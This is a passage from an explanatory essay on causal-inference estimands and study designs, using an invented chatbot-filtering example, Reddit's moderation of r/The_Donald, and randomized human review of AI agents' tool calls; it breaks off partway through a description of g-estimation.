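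| 1,000 casual | 0 | 200 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Among users who saw a warning, 27.5% misuse the chatbot, compared with 13% of those who didn't. The warning looks harmful because determined users see it more often. Athey and colleagues would keep only the 400 users whose two candidate replies differed. In this group, 17.5% of those who saw the warning misuse the chatbot, compared with 25% of those who saw the other reply, so the warning lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points. The analyst doesn't need to know which users are determined, because chance decided which reply each one saw.

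This identifies the effect of always sending the reply with the warning instead of the one without it, but only for users whose candidates differ, which leaves out 80% of users in the example. Replies with warnings may also be shorter or vaguer, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. Athey and colleagues therefore stress that it is not the effect of changing one feature while keeping the rest of the content the same. A provider that plans to make its model choose replies with warnings more often needs this combined effect, but one that plans to paste a standard warning under every reply needs a different estimate.

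If nobody logged the probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by running the model again with the same version, prompt and sampling settings. To check whether the replay is faithful, the analyst can take, for example, the users for whom 30% of the replayed replies contain a warning and see whether about 30% of them actually received one. Athey and colleagues exclude users for whom one kind of reply is almost certain, because their weights would be enormous, and acknowledge that this changes the population.

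In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) study features that can appear at several points in a text. They multiply the odds that each sentence contains the feature, as in Kennedy's policy, because earlier sentences may almost determine whether the next one contains it. To adjust for the rest of the text, they have a language model reproduce the text, then learn a summary of the other relevant content from the model's internal representations.

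This identifies what the average response would be if the feature appeared more or less often at a given position, provided that people saw randomly assigned texts and the feature can change without altering the other relevant content of the same sentence. The second condition is plausible for a specific argument but not for something like a passage's ideology, because changing the ideology would change most of the wording.

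Nakamura and Imai also change Kennedy's policy in a way that matters for positivity. Their odds depend on which earlier sentences had the feature but not on the rest of the text. The equivalent for the chatbot would be to ignore the signal and filter every account at the same rate. In the original records, without week-1 filtering, filtering 56% of accounts regardless of signal, the same share the staff filtered, would raise the risk from 0.18 to 0.202. We couldn't compute the risk under this policy from the altered records, because the policy would leave some high-signal accounts unfiltered.

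Nakamura and Imai tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 to 5,000 people, where its 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. They then applied it to a survey experiment on whether the United States should support protesters in Hong Kong. The feature was an argument that the US had already committed itself to Hong Kong's autonomy. Making the argument more likely in the first sentence noticeably changed the average response, but making it more likely in the second sentence had much less effect. Everyone who read three sentences had seen the argument, so they dropped these people and kept 2,085 of about 4,050. The result therefore applies to two-sentence texts.

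### Whether anyone needs the answer

The main objection to this approach is that researchers may precisely answer a question nobody asked. Schomaker and colleagues themselves raise a version of this objection, saying that modified policies redefine the question, which may not suit a pharmacologist who needs to know what concentration to aim for.

The best reply is that many real decisions are small shifts, such as lowering a cut-off slightly or hiring a few more reviewers, and comparing "always" with "never" is irrelevant to them. If the provider in the altered example is thinking about filtering somewhat more low-signal accounts, the δ table is close to what it needs.

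The reply fails when the decision is large. If the provider wants to know whether it could scrap the week-2 filter, it needs to know what high-signal accounts would do without it, and no value of δ can show that. Worse, the table could mislead a manager into concluding that filtering hardly matters, because the risk only varies between 0.14 and 0.16. The range is narrow because staff already filter every account where filtering probably does the most good.

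It can also fail when the data support the shift but nobody could carry it out. Software could double the odds of filtering for each account, but a memo asking reviewers to be stricter would probably affect some accounts much more than others. In their main application, Díaz and colleagues study what would happen to intensive-care patients with respiratory failure if a measure of blood oxygen were 50 units higher. The data may well support this shift, but doctors could raise blood oxygen in several ways, and these might affect survival differently.

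Finally, the effect of a shift, like a population intervention effect, depends on how much filtering accounts were already getting. Without week-1 filtering, doubling the odds lowers the risk by 1.3 points under the staff's original habits and by 0.3 points under their new ones. The filter is equally effective in both cases, but a provider that compared the two figures could wrongly conclude that it had stopped working.

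### Four ways to handle the gap

A provider that wanted to evaluate "never filter" but has only the altered records can do one of four things:

| Option | Result without week-1 filtering | What the provider has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the original quantity | "Never filter" is between 0.04 and 0.64 | A wide range |
| Extrapolate with a model | "Never filter" is 0.19, 0.25 or 0.28, depending on the model | An assumption that the data cannot check |
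| Restrict the population | Among low-signal accounts, week-2 filtering lowers the risk from 0.10 to 0.05 | No answer for high-signal accounts |
| Change the policy | "Filter only when the signal is high" is 0.16 | A different question |

The bounds are wide here because 60% of the accounts lack data on the missing action. They can be narrower for other policies. With filtering in week 1 only, 20% of accounts have a high signal, so the risk is between 0.08 and 0.28. Assumptions can also narrow the bounds. If filtering never makes an account more dangerous, an unfiltered high-signal account has a risk of at least 0.20, and the risk under "never filter" is at least 0.16. A provider that would scrap the filter only if the risk stayed below 0.10 would then keep it.

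**Extrapolation** gives a single number, but that number can depend heavily on the model. Filtering lowers the risk among low-signal accounts from 0.10 to 0.05. If it also lowers the risk among high-signal accounts by five percentage points, their unfiltered risk is 0.25 and the value of "never filter" is 0.19. The value is 0.28 if filtering instead halves their risk, and 0.25 if it changes their odds by the same ratio as for low-signal accounts. All three models fit the altered records perfectly, and we know that 0.28 is right only because we invented the example. A provider could reasonably extrapolate if it had outside evidence about high-signal accounts, perhaps from before staff changed their habits, but it should also report the values from other plausible models.

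**Restricting the population** works if the remaining group is the one the provider cares about. Low-signal accounts are a sensible group for studying week-2 filtering, but not for comparing always filtering with never filtering, because week-1 filtering changes which accounts have a low signal. To compare policies over both weeks, the provider has to choose the group using information from before week 1.

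Changing the policy is the best option if the provider might adopt the new one. If the provider only wants a number it can estimate, reporting bounds on the original quantity is more honest, even if they are very wide. In either case, the provider needs to describe the result accurately, even if the wording is clumsy. If it finds that doubling the odds of filtering, when staff already filter every high-signal account, lowers the risk by 0.3 points, it would be false to report that filtering lowers the risk by 0.3 points.

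## Starting from the study design

Many economists look for credible variation first and settle the exact estimand afterwards. They look for cases where something unrelated to people's likely outcomes determined who got the intervention, such as a lottery, a staged rollout or a sudden change of rules. They then accept the effect that this variation identifies, even if it applies to a narrower group than they had in mind. Companies that run online experiments often work the same way. Their software randomizes who gets a feature, and they take the difference between the two groups as their answer.

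Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, traces this approach in economics to the late 1980s and gives much of the credit to a 1986 paper by LaLonde. LaLonde took a job training programme that already had a randomized evaluation and found that the usual econometric methods could not reliably reproduce its results from non-experimental data. According to Imbens, this had a profound impact on economists and helped persuade Congress to require experiments for many federal programmes.

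### Draft lotteries and railway stations

One of Imbens's main examples is Joshua Angrist's study of how military service affected men's later earnings. Veterans and other men differ in too many ways for a simple comparison, but during the Vietnam War a lottery decided which men the US government could draft. The lottery number is an instrument, meaning a variable that changes who gets the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. Some men volunteered whatever their number, and others never served. In 1994 Imbens and Angrist showed that such an instrument identifies the local average treatment effect (LATE), which is the average effect among compliers, the people whose treatment it changed. The result also requires that draft eligibility never kept out a man who would otherwise have joined.

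Both the method and the main objection to it also apply to the chatbot. In the original records, 1,000 accounts had no week-1 filtering, and 600 of them had a high signal. Suppose staff still make the week-2 decisions for these accounts, but software shows them a reminder about a random half. With the reminder, they filter 90% of high-signal accounts instead of 80%, and 50% of low-signal accounts instead of 20%. Per 1,000 accounts, the reminder leads staff to filter 60 more high-signal accounts, which prevents 12 incidents, and 120 more low-signal accounts, which prevents 6. The LATE is therefore 18 incidents prevented per 180 extra filtered accounts, or 0.10.

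Suppose the provider had instead tested an alert that made staff filter every high-signal account and changed nothing else. Staff would then filter 120 more accounts, which would prevent 24 incidents, so the LATE would be 0.20. The average effect over all 1,000 accounts is 0.14, which neither experiment estimates.

Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, makes this objection with an invented example about railway stations in China. The World Bank wants to know whether stations reduce poverty, and its economists use the government's placement of cities in a special infrastructure zone as their instrument. The LATE is then the average effect in cities that built a station because of the zone. Deaton sees no reason to expect the Bank or the Chinese government to want to know that average. He thinks researchers have let the choice of instrument determine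 the question. He compares them to people who have some control over a light but let it fall where it may, and then claim that whatever it illuminates is what they were looking for.

Deaton objects that nobody said in advance which cities the LATE would average over. He doesn't mind that it is local, since many methods have that property. He also thinks the differences between cities are the most interesting part, because they would reveal how stations reduce poverty, and an average hides them.

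Imbens replies that critics should separate the choice of question from the choice of method. He worries that researchers may avoid important questions, such as the effects of mergers or macroeconomic policy, because they are hard to study with randomized experiments. But once a question allows an experiment, he sees nothing to gain from letting people choose their own treatment. He also agrees that the LATE is often not what researchers set out to learn. The draft lottery can't show how service would affect men too unhealthy ever to serve, so any estimate for them requires extra assumptions. He would report the LATE and the extrapolation separately, so that readers can see which part is well supported. Sometimes the LATE is the right target. If the government wanted to compensate men whom the draft had forced to serve, the compliers would be the right group to study.

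Imbens thinks that reporting only bounds for the whole population can leave out useful information. Suppose a provider randomizes a filter that can't run on half of its accounts because they use an old app. In one scenario, the filter lowers the risk by 10 points where it runs, and accounts on the old app have a 10% risk. In another, it raises the risk by 10 points where it runs, and accounts on the old app have a 30% risk. In both, the bounds on its effect across all accounts run from a 10-point reduction to a 40-point increase. A provider that saw only these bounds could not tell whether the filter had helped or harmed the accounts it ran on.

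He also argues that several imperfect studies can inform a decision together. If California were considering smaller classes, it could use a randomized experiment from Tennessee, a study of an Israeli class-size rule and a study of natural variation in Connecticut, though none of them would directly show the effect in California. The experiment would be the most credible, but Connecticut probably resembles California most.

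The *Journal of Economic Literature* published both papers in 2010. Deaton added a note saying that he had clarified some points in response to Imbens but stood by his arguments. Their positions are closer than their tone suggests. Deaton complains that researchers skip defining the parameter, and Imbens describes stating the object of interest at the outset as standard practice. They mostly disagree about what to do when the design identifies something other than that parameter.

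The chatbot provider can combine Imbens's random variation with at least a rough version of Deaton's theory about why effects differ. It knows how the reminder changed filtering at each signal level, so it can calculate the effect separately for high-signal accounts (0.20) and low-signal ones (0.05), then average over all accounts to get 0.14. This works only if the accounts whose filtering the reminder changed are typical of others with the same signal.

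### Staged rollouts

Companies often launch a safeguard in one region before another. The simplest analysis is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a region without the safeguard from the change in a region that has just received it. It assumes common trends, meaning that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard.

Suppose two regions start with 10 incidents each, and neither would have changed on its own:

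| Region | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (safeguard from period 2) | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Late (safeguard from period 3) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Between periods 1 and 2, incidents fall by 2 in the early region and don't change in the late region. The difference is −2, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, incidents fall by 2 in the late region and by 4 in the early region. Using the early region as the comparison gives −2 − (−4) = +2, so the safeguard seems to have caused two extra incidents, although it lowered incidents in both regions. The result is wrong because the calculation treats the early region's fall, which the safeguard caused, as the change that would have happened without the safeguard.

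For years, most economists would have analyzed these data with a two-way fixed-effects regression. Here the regression gives the two comparisons equal weight, so its estimate is exactly zero. That estimate is wrong because the effect in the early region grows. If it had stayed at −2, both comparisons would have given −2 and the regression would have been right.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that with staged rollouts this regression always gives a weighted average of two-group comparisons. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) summarises the result and uses the common name "forbidden comparisons" for those that use already treated units as controls. Adding a third region that never gets the safeguard and stays at 10 helps, but does not remove them:

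| Comparison | Estimate | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Early region with the untreated region | −4 | 1/3 |
| Late region with the untreated region | −2 | 1/3 |
| Early region with the late region, before the late one starts | −2 | 1/6 |
| Late region with the early region, after the early one has started | +2 | 1/6 |

The regression estimate is now −2, but the safeguard's effects were −2 and −6 in the early region and −2 in the late one, an average of −3.3. The regression's weights depend on the size of each group and on how long its treatment status differs from its comparison group's, neither of which is related to what the provider wants to know.

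*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) describes the same problem in terms of the effects themselves. Under common trends, the regression estimates a weighted sum of effects, and some weights may be negative. With only the early and late regions, the weights are 1 for the early region's first effect, −1/2 for its second and 1/2 for the late region's effect:

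1 × (−2) − 1/2 × (−6) + 1/2 × (−2) = 0

The early region's largest success therefore counts against the safeguard.

This problem can also arise when two groups start on the same day with different doses, as *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains. Suppose incidents fall from 10 to 8 in a region that sets its filter to level 2, and from 10 to 7 in a region that sets its filter to level 1. The regression estimate is then one additional incident per level, even though incidents fell in both regions. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) extends Goodman-Bacon's decomposition to rollouts where both the timing and the dose vary. Such cases are common. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* surveyed papers in the *American Economic Review* that used the regression and found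 that less than 10% had a simple staged rollout.

### Group-time effects

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna start instead by defining a separate effect for each group and period. If g is the period in which a group starts treatment, its effect in period t is

ATT(g, t) = E[Yt(g) − Yt(never) | the group started in g]

where ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. To estimate it, the analyst compares the group's change since just before it started with the change in groups that haven't started yet or never will. Already treated groups can't serve as comparisons.

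With only the early and late regions, this gives −2 for the early region in period 2 and no estimate for period 3, because no untreated region remains. Without further assumptions, the provider can't separate the later effects from a general change. With the third region, the method recovers all three effects.

The provider still has to choose how to combine these effects. Averaging over treated region-periods gives −3.3. Averaging within each region first gives −3, since the early region's average is −4 and the late region's is −2. The effect is −2 in the first period after launch and −6 in the second. A provider deciding whether to keep the safeguard probably cares most about the −6, although that figure comes from one region.

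This narrows the gap between question-first and design-first researchers. The method relies on a rollout for its variation, but researchers specify the comparison before estimating anything. That comparison is between starting when the group did and never starting, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the late region had launched earlier, or what the safeguard would do in regions that chose not to adopt it.

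Rollouts are rarely random. *A fully Bayesian causal factor model* (Schmidt, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a programme in England that employed people with relevant lived experience to encourage testing and treatment for hepatitis C. The 22 regional health networks could appoint these peer workers from 2018, and networks that were more ready and willing tended to appoint them earlier. By May 2021, five networks had employed none and five had employed more than one.

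Schmidt and colleagues define their main effect as the number of patients each network found minus the number it would have found with no peer workers. They then predict the missing outcomes with a model that uses patterns shared across networks and accounts for how the rollout happened. In their simulations, omitting the rollout from the model could produce intervals that contained the true value too rarely.

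They concluded that peer workers increased the number of patients found, and that the effect grew with the cumulative months of peer work. Networks that started early would therefore have been poor comparisons for those that started late. The model also assumes that a network never reduces its number of peer workers, which fits these data but would not fit a provider that tightens a filter in March and relaxes it in May.

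### Turning a measure on and off

Sometimes a provider can't find separate regions because its users interact or all accounts share the same reviewers. It can then run a switchback experiment, in which it turns a measure on and off for the whole service and randomly chooses which periods get it. The provider then compares periods instead of people.

Suppose a service has 100 incidents an hour without human review of risky messages. Review prevents 20 incidents in the hour when it is on. It also prevents 10 in the next hour, because some of the people it stopped have not come back yet. This second effect is carryover, and it changes what the experiment estimates:

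| Schedule | Average with review on | Average with review off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate every hour | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| Flip a coin every hour | 75 | 95 | −20 |
| Flip a coin every four hours | 71.25 | 98.75 | −27.5 |
| Flip a coin every four hours and ignore the first hour of each block | 70 | 100 | −30 |

Leaving review on permanently would reduce incidents from 100 an hour to 70, so only the last schedule measures the effect of a permanent change. The hourly coin flip measures the effect of one hour of review within that same hour. That could be useful to a provider that turns review on only during busy periods, though the provider would still need to add the carryover to count all the incidents prevented.

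Carryover can also make a measure look more effective than it is. If people wait for review to end and then try again, each hour of review might prevent 20 incidents and add 10 to the next hour. Turning review on and off every other hour would show a reduction of 30 incidents per hour, although permanent review would achieve only 10.

Longer blocks reduce the influence of carryover but leave fewer independent comparisons. Four weeks allow 672 coin flips with one-hour blocks but only 168 with four-hour blocks, and ignoring the first hour of each four-hour block discards a quarter of the data. Before seeing the results, the provider also has to judge how long carryover lasts. If users take months to adapt, a four-week switchback can't measure the effect of permanent review, even with careful randomization.

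A fixed-effects regression doesn't remove this problem. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020), which studies experiments that treat the same units repeatedly, notes that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's well-known analysis of the regression assumes there is no carryover. AI companies can also randomize at individual steps within an agent's run, where carryover is again a central issue.

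### A single series before and after

Often a provider has changed its whole service once and has no comparison group. An interrupted time series then uses the service's own past. The analyst fits a trend to the period before the change and extends it to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A simple version is

Yt = β0 + β1T + β2D + β3P + error

where T counts the days since the start of the data, D is 1 after the change and P counts the days since the change. β1 is the old trend, β2 is the immediate jump and β3 is the change in slope.

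An interrupted time series can show whether and when incidents departed from their earlier pattern after a new filter was introduced. It accounts for a steady decline that was already under way, which would look like an effect of the filter if we only compared averages before and after. It can't separate the filter's effect from that of something else that happened in the same week, such as a new model or a news story. Adding a comparison series without the filter helps if the other events affected both series.

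Companies also tend to act after bad weeks. Suppose incidents vary between 80 and 120 a week around a stable average of 100, and a provider tightens its filter after a week with 120. The next week will have about 100 incidents on average even if the change has no effect, which looks like a 17% improvement. A long series of weekly counts makes this mistake easier to spot.

When a system is changed several times, each change shifts the baseline for the next. Suppose a filter lowers weekly incidents from 100 to 80, and account suspensions then lower them to 70. The effect of the suspensions is −10 compared with a service that keeps the filter but suspends no one. The combined effect of both measures is −30, compared with a service that has neither. The effect of suspensions without the filter can't be estimated from this series.

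### Three steps against r/The_Donald

Reddit's treatment of r/The_Donald, a community (or "subreddit") for supporters of Donald Trump, shows how much this matters in practice. The case predates today's AI services but has the same structure of increasingly strict measures. On 26 June 2019 Reddit quarantined the subreddit, which removed it from search results and showed visitors a warning. On 26 February 2020 Reddit removed several moderators and let only approved users start new threads. On 29 June 2020 it banned the subreddit.

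*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied only the quarantine. It extended the subreddit's own trend from the 180 days before the quarantine, then checked whether the change was unusual compared with 100 other subreddits where its members also posted. The number of new users fell by 58%. Posting rose by 3.7%, which was not unusual compared with the other subreddits, and racist language did not change significantly.

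Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, also studied the quarantine but found a decrease in posting. They used data from the 30 weeks before the quarantine to forecast later activity, with a model that learns trends and weekly patterns. Over the next 30 weeks, new threads were 8.5% below the forecast and comments were 10.7% below.

These results can both be right, because Chandrasekharan and colleagues estimated the immediate jump at the quarantine, whereas Trujillo and Cresci averaged the gap over 30 weeks. Trujillo and Cresci also found a spike in activity that lasted about two days, followed by a decline. The quarantine could therefore have increased posting at first and reduced it later.

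Choosing a comparison group was also difficult. In 63 of the 100 related subreddits, the number of new users also fell significantly. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think the quarantine probably caused some of this, because the subreddits shared members. If so, the comparison understates the effect, much as the early region did in the rollout example. Trujillo and Cresci avoided control subreddits partly because of this overlap, but that left their estimates more exposed to outside events.

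| Study and step | Compared with | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues: quarantine | The subreddit's earlier trend, checked against 100 related subreddits | New users −58%, posts +3.7% |
| Trujillo and Cresci: quarantine, inside the subreddit | Forecast from the 30 weeks before | New threads −8.5%, comments −10.7% |
| Trujillo and Cresci: quarantine, core users elsewhere on Reddit | Forecast from the 30 weeks before | New threads −0.9% (not significant), comments −17.9% |
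| Trujillo and Cresci: restriction, core users elsewhere on Reddit | Forecast from 30 weeks during the quarantine | New threads −33.2%, comments −6.6% (interval from −14% to +1.2%) |

Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the restriction had stronger effects than the quarantine. This holds for new threads but not for comments. The two steps also have different baselines, because the restriction is compared with the 30 weeks before it, a period that started about five weeks after the quarantine. The estimates for the restriction therefore measure what it added to the quarantine. Restricting the subreddit without quarantining it first might have had a larger or smaller effect.

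Another reason to be careful with the results for core users is that Trujillo and Cresci defined them as people who had posted in the subreddit in each of the 30 weeks before the quarantine. This definition excludes anyone who stopped posting during that period, so some decline was likely afterwards whatever Reddit did. If 1% of such people normally stop each week, an average of 14% would be missing over the next 30 weeks. Inside the subreddit, the number of core users commenting each day was 23% below the forecast, and ordinary departures could explain a good part of that.

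The findings on toxicity depend even more on the comparison. Inside the subreddit, core users' comments became less toxic immediately after the quarantine, but toxicity then rose and passed its earlier level about six months later. Trujillo and Cresci call this a strong long-term increase caused by the quarantine. But toxicity was already rising before the quarantine, and over the full 30 weeks it was about 6% below their forecast. The quarantine may have made the later rise steeper, but the higher level doesn't show that the quarantine made comments more toxic than they would otherwise have been.

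Outside events also made the restriction's effect harder to measure. The protests after the murder of George Floyd began three months later, and toxicity surged. Over the full window, median toxicity among core users elsewhere on Reddit increased by 3.9%. When Trujillo and Cresci shortened the window to 12 weeks on each side of the restriction, that increase disappeared (−0.14%), but the share of severely toxic comments was still 3.5% above the forecast. The full window also included the subreddit's ban, when Reddit closed about 2,000 others.

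r/The_Donald had been inactive for several weeks by the time it was banned, so an interrupted time series would find that the ban had no effect on posting there. That would be correct for a ban that follows a restriction, but we could infer almost nothing from it about the effect of a ban in June 2019, when the subreddit was among the most active on the site.

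## What happens after the first intervention

Reddit's earlier measures against r/The_Donald had left almost nothing for the eventual ban to stop. An intervention's effect also depends on what comes after it. Filtering accounts in week 1 helps a lot if nobody acts in week 2, but much less if staff would have caught the same accounts then anyway.

A continuation policy is the rule for every decision after the one under study. The effect of acting at one decision, given the history so far and a stated continuation policy, is a blip effect. For a history h and a continuation policy π, it is

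b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

where Y(1; π) is the outcome if the provider acts now and follows π afterwards, and Y(0; π) is the outcome if it holds back now and follows π afterwards. Week-1 filtering in the chatbot example has a different blip effect under almost every continuation policy:

| What the provider does in week 2 | Effect of week-1 filtering |
|---|---|
| Filters nobody | −0.12 |
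| Filters everyone | −0.06 |
| Leaves it to the staff's usual practice | −0.06 |
| Filters only high-signal accounts | −0.04 |
| Repeats whatever it did in week 1 | −0.20 |

The last row compares always filtering (0.08) with never filtering (0.28). The joint effect from the first section is therefore also a blip effect whose continuation policy repeats the first decision.

An analyst can add blip effects to get the effect of a whole policy, provided the continuations match. The effects of filtering only in week 1 and only in week 2 don't add up to the effect of always filtering, but the blip effects do if the analyst starts from the last decision. Turning on filtering in week 2 lowers the risk by 0.14, and adding it in week 1, given that everyone will have it in week 2, lowers the risk by another 0.06. The total reduction of 0.20 is the effect of always filtering.

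The starting points from the earlier sections lead to different answers here. An analyst who starts from the study design gets whatever followed the first intervention in that study, which was the staff's usual practice in the coin-flip comparison. Starting from the question means asking what the provider will do next, and the data may contain few examples of that.

### Randomizing the same person many times

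Hernán and Robins noted that researchers seldom randomize treatment at every decision time. Phones have made this much easier. In a micro-randomized trial, software repeatedly randomizes whether the same person receives a small intervention. An exercise app could flip a coin five times a day for six weeks to decide whether to suggest a walk, giving each user 210 random assignments.

Researchers usually analyse such trials by estimating excursion effects. An excursion is a short departure from the trial's randomization, such as "send a suggestion now, then none for the rest of the day". The excursion effect compares two excursions, averaging over the treatments people had received before.

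This average depends on the probabilities used in the trial. In the chatbot records, week-2 filtering lowers the risk by 0.11 on average across all 2,000 accounts, half of which had filtering in week 1. If the provider had filtered 90% of accounts in week 1, fewer would have had a high signal by week 2, and the average would have been about 0.09. If it had filtered none, the average would have been 0.14.

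Excursion effects may look like a special kind of estimand for phone apps. Guo, Richardson and Robins (2021), in *Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health'*, argue that one can write them as target trials. They were replying to a paper by Qian and colleagues, and they use post-menopausal hormone therapy as their example. Suppose researchers enrol women on a fixed date four years into a set of medical records. The women are within ten years of menopause, have not taken hormones for a year and have no medical reason to avoid them. The trial randomly assigns them to one of two strategies:

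- take hormones for one year, then none for the remaining years of follow-up
- take no hormones during the whole follow-up

The outcome is breast cancer by the end of follow-up. For women with characteristics S, the estimand is

β(S) = log of E[Y(past, 1, 0, …, 0) | S] / E[Y(past, 0, 0, …, 0) | S]

where "past" is the treatment each woman had actually received before enrolment. This is an excursion effect, because both strategies depart from ordinary care and the average runs over past treatment.

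This trial is hypothetical, so it doesn't have to start in year four. The analyst can start a new trial at every date in the records and enrol each woman in all the trials for which she is eligible. Guo and colleagues show that the estimand and the formula that identifies it are then the same as in Qian and colleagues' micro-randomized trial. However, the app's designers know the treatment probabilities, whereas the hormone researchers have to estimate them and assume that the records include every confounder.

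A target trial also requires the analyst to specify the continuation, because "none for the remaining years" is part of the treatment strategy. When Hernán and colleagues analysed hormone therapy and similar questions as a series of trials, they compared continuous treatment with no treatment. Guo and colleagues express that contrast as a blip effect in which each later decision repeats the one before, as in the last row of the chatbot table.

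Sometimes a trial's own rules limit the choice of continuation. If the exercise app never sends suggestions while someone is driving, the data can't be used to estimate the effect of always sending them from now on, because that policy includes suggestions during driving. The data can still be used to estimate the effect of one suggestion followed by none. Guo and colleagues point out that no treatment after the blip is often the only fixed continuation that such a trial can identify without more assumptions.

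They also warn against fitting a separate model for every combination of starting date and follow-up length. In some families of models built this way, the same fitted model can give two estimates of the average outcome under a single policy that have opposite signs and differ by many standard errors. Blip effects that condition on the full history don't have this problem, since no blip effect restricts the value of another. These effects are also useful for testing whether an intervention does anything. If the blip effect under one continuation policy is zero at every decision and for every history, then no policy has any effect.

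### Evaluating a policy that few runs followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data collected under another. This is easy for a single decision, but as the number of decisions grows, the analyst soon runs out of recorded sequences that match the policy being evaluated.

If software flips a fair coin at each of ten decisions, only one run in 1,024 will match a given policy from start to end. Arena, which publishes leaderboards of AI models, counted 128,244 sessions with AI agents in one week of 2026, averaging about 16.5 tool calls each. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, and a tool call is its request to run a program or change a database.) If every session had included 16 coin flips, about two from the whole week would have matched the policy. Inverse probability weighting would count each of them as 65,536 sessions.

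G-estimation avoids this by using runs that matched the target policy only partly. The analyst estimates how much each later decision changed the outcome, then corrects the outcome for decisions that differ from the target policy's. The chatbot records are small enough to do this by hand.

In week 2, filtering lowers the risk by 0.20 for high-signal accounts and by 0.05 for low-signal ones. To evaluate a policy that filters nobody in week 2, the analyst adds back the corresponding amount for each account that staff filtered. To evaluate a policy that filters only high-signal accounts, the analyst subtracts 0.20 for each high-signal account that staff left alone and adds 0.05 for each low-signal account that they filtered.

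| Week-2 policy | Incidents per 1,000 without week-1 filtering | Incidents per 1,000 with week-1 filtering | Blip effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice (no correction) | 180 | 120 | −0.06 |
| Filter nobody | 180 + 96 + 4 = 280 | 120 + 32 + 8 = 160 | −0.12 |
| Filter only high signals | 180 − 24 + 4 = 160 | 120 − 8 + 8 = 120 | −0.04 |

Every row uses all 2,000 accounts. Weighting would estimate the value of "never filter" from only the 440 accounts that had no filtering in either week.

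A structural nested mean model is a formula for the blip effects at every decision, and the corrections depend on that formula being right. In the example, the formula has one number for high signals and another for low ones, which is right because we constructed the data that way. A wrong formula can still give the correct average for one estimand while giving the wrong answer for another. If the analyst assumed that week-2 filtering had the same effect on every account, g-estimation would give −0.11, which is the correct average. But correcting every filtered account by 0.11 would give 242 and 155 incidents per 1,000, so the estimated effect of week-1 filtering with nobody filtered in week 2 would be −0.09 instead of −0.12.

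### Reviewing an agent's tool calls

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to AI agents in *Knowing When to Intervene*. A company that runs a customer-support agent could have a person or a stronger model review each tool call before the agent executes it, but this is slow and expensive, so the company wants to know which calls are worth reviewing. It can't tell from ordinary benchmark results, which show where an agent failed but not whether a review would have prevented the failure.

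Sawarni and colleagues' experiment works like a micro-randomized trial. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, software records the proposal and the history so far, then randomly assigns the proposal to review or direct execution. The agent then continues, and the process repeats at its next proposal. The number of decisions varies from run to run and can depend on earlier reviews. The researchers treat the agent as a black box, so they need its inputs and outputs but not its internal state.

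They define effects for groups of decisions, such as all proposals to cancel an order. If G is the group and g is the coin-flip policy, the group's average blip effect is

τ(G; π) = E_g[sum of b(h; π) over decisions in G] / E_g[number of decisions in G]

The subscript g means that the average runs over the histories that arise when a coin decides every review. From this they get two estimands, and they add a third for whole policies:

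| Estimand | Formula | Later reviews | Extra assumption for their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomized continuation | τ(G; g) | A coin continues to decide | None about how effects vary |
| Blip with no-treatment continuation | τ(G; 0) | None | The formula for blip effects is right |
| Policy gain | Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π_0) | The policy decides from start to end | The formulas for both policies are right |

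Here V is the policy value, π_G reviews every call in the group and no others, and π_0 never reviews anything.

All three estimands also need the four assumptions from the first section. The coin flip guarantees sequential exchangeability and positivity, but the analyst still has to assume consistency and no interference between runs.

The second estimand is the average effect of a review when no reviews follow it but about half of the agent's earlier calls have already been reviewed. As in the chatbot's week 2, this average could differ from the effect of a single review in a run that otherwise has none, because an agent may benefit less from a review if a reviewer has already fixed its earlier mistakes.

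### Why the first estimand is easier

In the blip with randomized continuation, a coin flip determines every review after the current decision, just as it did when the data were collected. The analyst therefore needs to weight only for the current decision, and the weight is two however long the run continues.

Sawarni and colleagues use augmented inverse probability weighting, which combines this weight with predictions of the outcome. Let m(h, 1) and m(h, 0) be the predicted outcomes with and without review, A the actual assignment (1 for review) and e(h) the probability of review. Each decision gets the score

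D = m(h, 1) − m(h, 0) + A/e(h) × [Y − m(h, 1)] − (1 − A)/(1 − e(h)) × [Y − m(h, 0)]

and the estimate is the average score in the group. The predictions come from a model fitted to other runs, so that a run's own outcome can't influence them.

Even bad predictions leave the average correct. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time with review and 50% without, but the model predicts 70% either way. For decisions with review, the average score is 2 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.2. For decisions without it, the average is −2 × (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.4. Half of the decisions get review, so the overall average is 0.3, the true effect. Better predictions would only make the estimate less noisy.

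This is the best-supported of the three estimates, but it applies to a continuation in which each call has a 50% chance of review, and few companies plan to review calls that way. A company that intends to review about 10% of calls could randomize at that rate, which would bring the continuation closer to what it actually does. It would then need roughly 2.8 times as many decisions for the same precision, because reviews would be rare.

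### G-estimation for the other two

When the continuation differs from the coin flips, Sawarni and colleagues use structural nested mean models and g-estimation. The procedure for a given continuation policy is the chatbot calculation with more decisions and more variables:

1. Choose a formula for the blip effects. Theirs multiplies recorded features of the history, f(h), by coefficients β. The features include which tool the agent wants to use and whether an earlier call returned an error.
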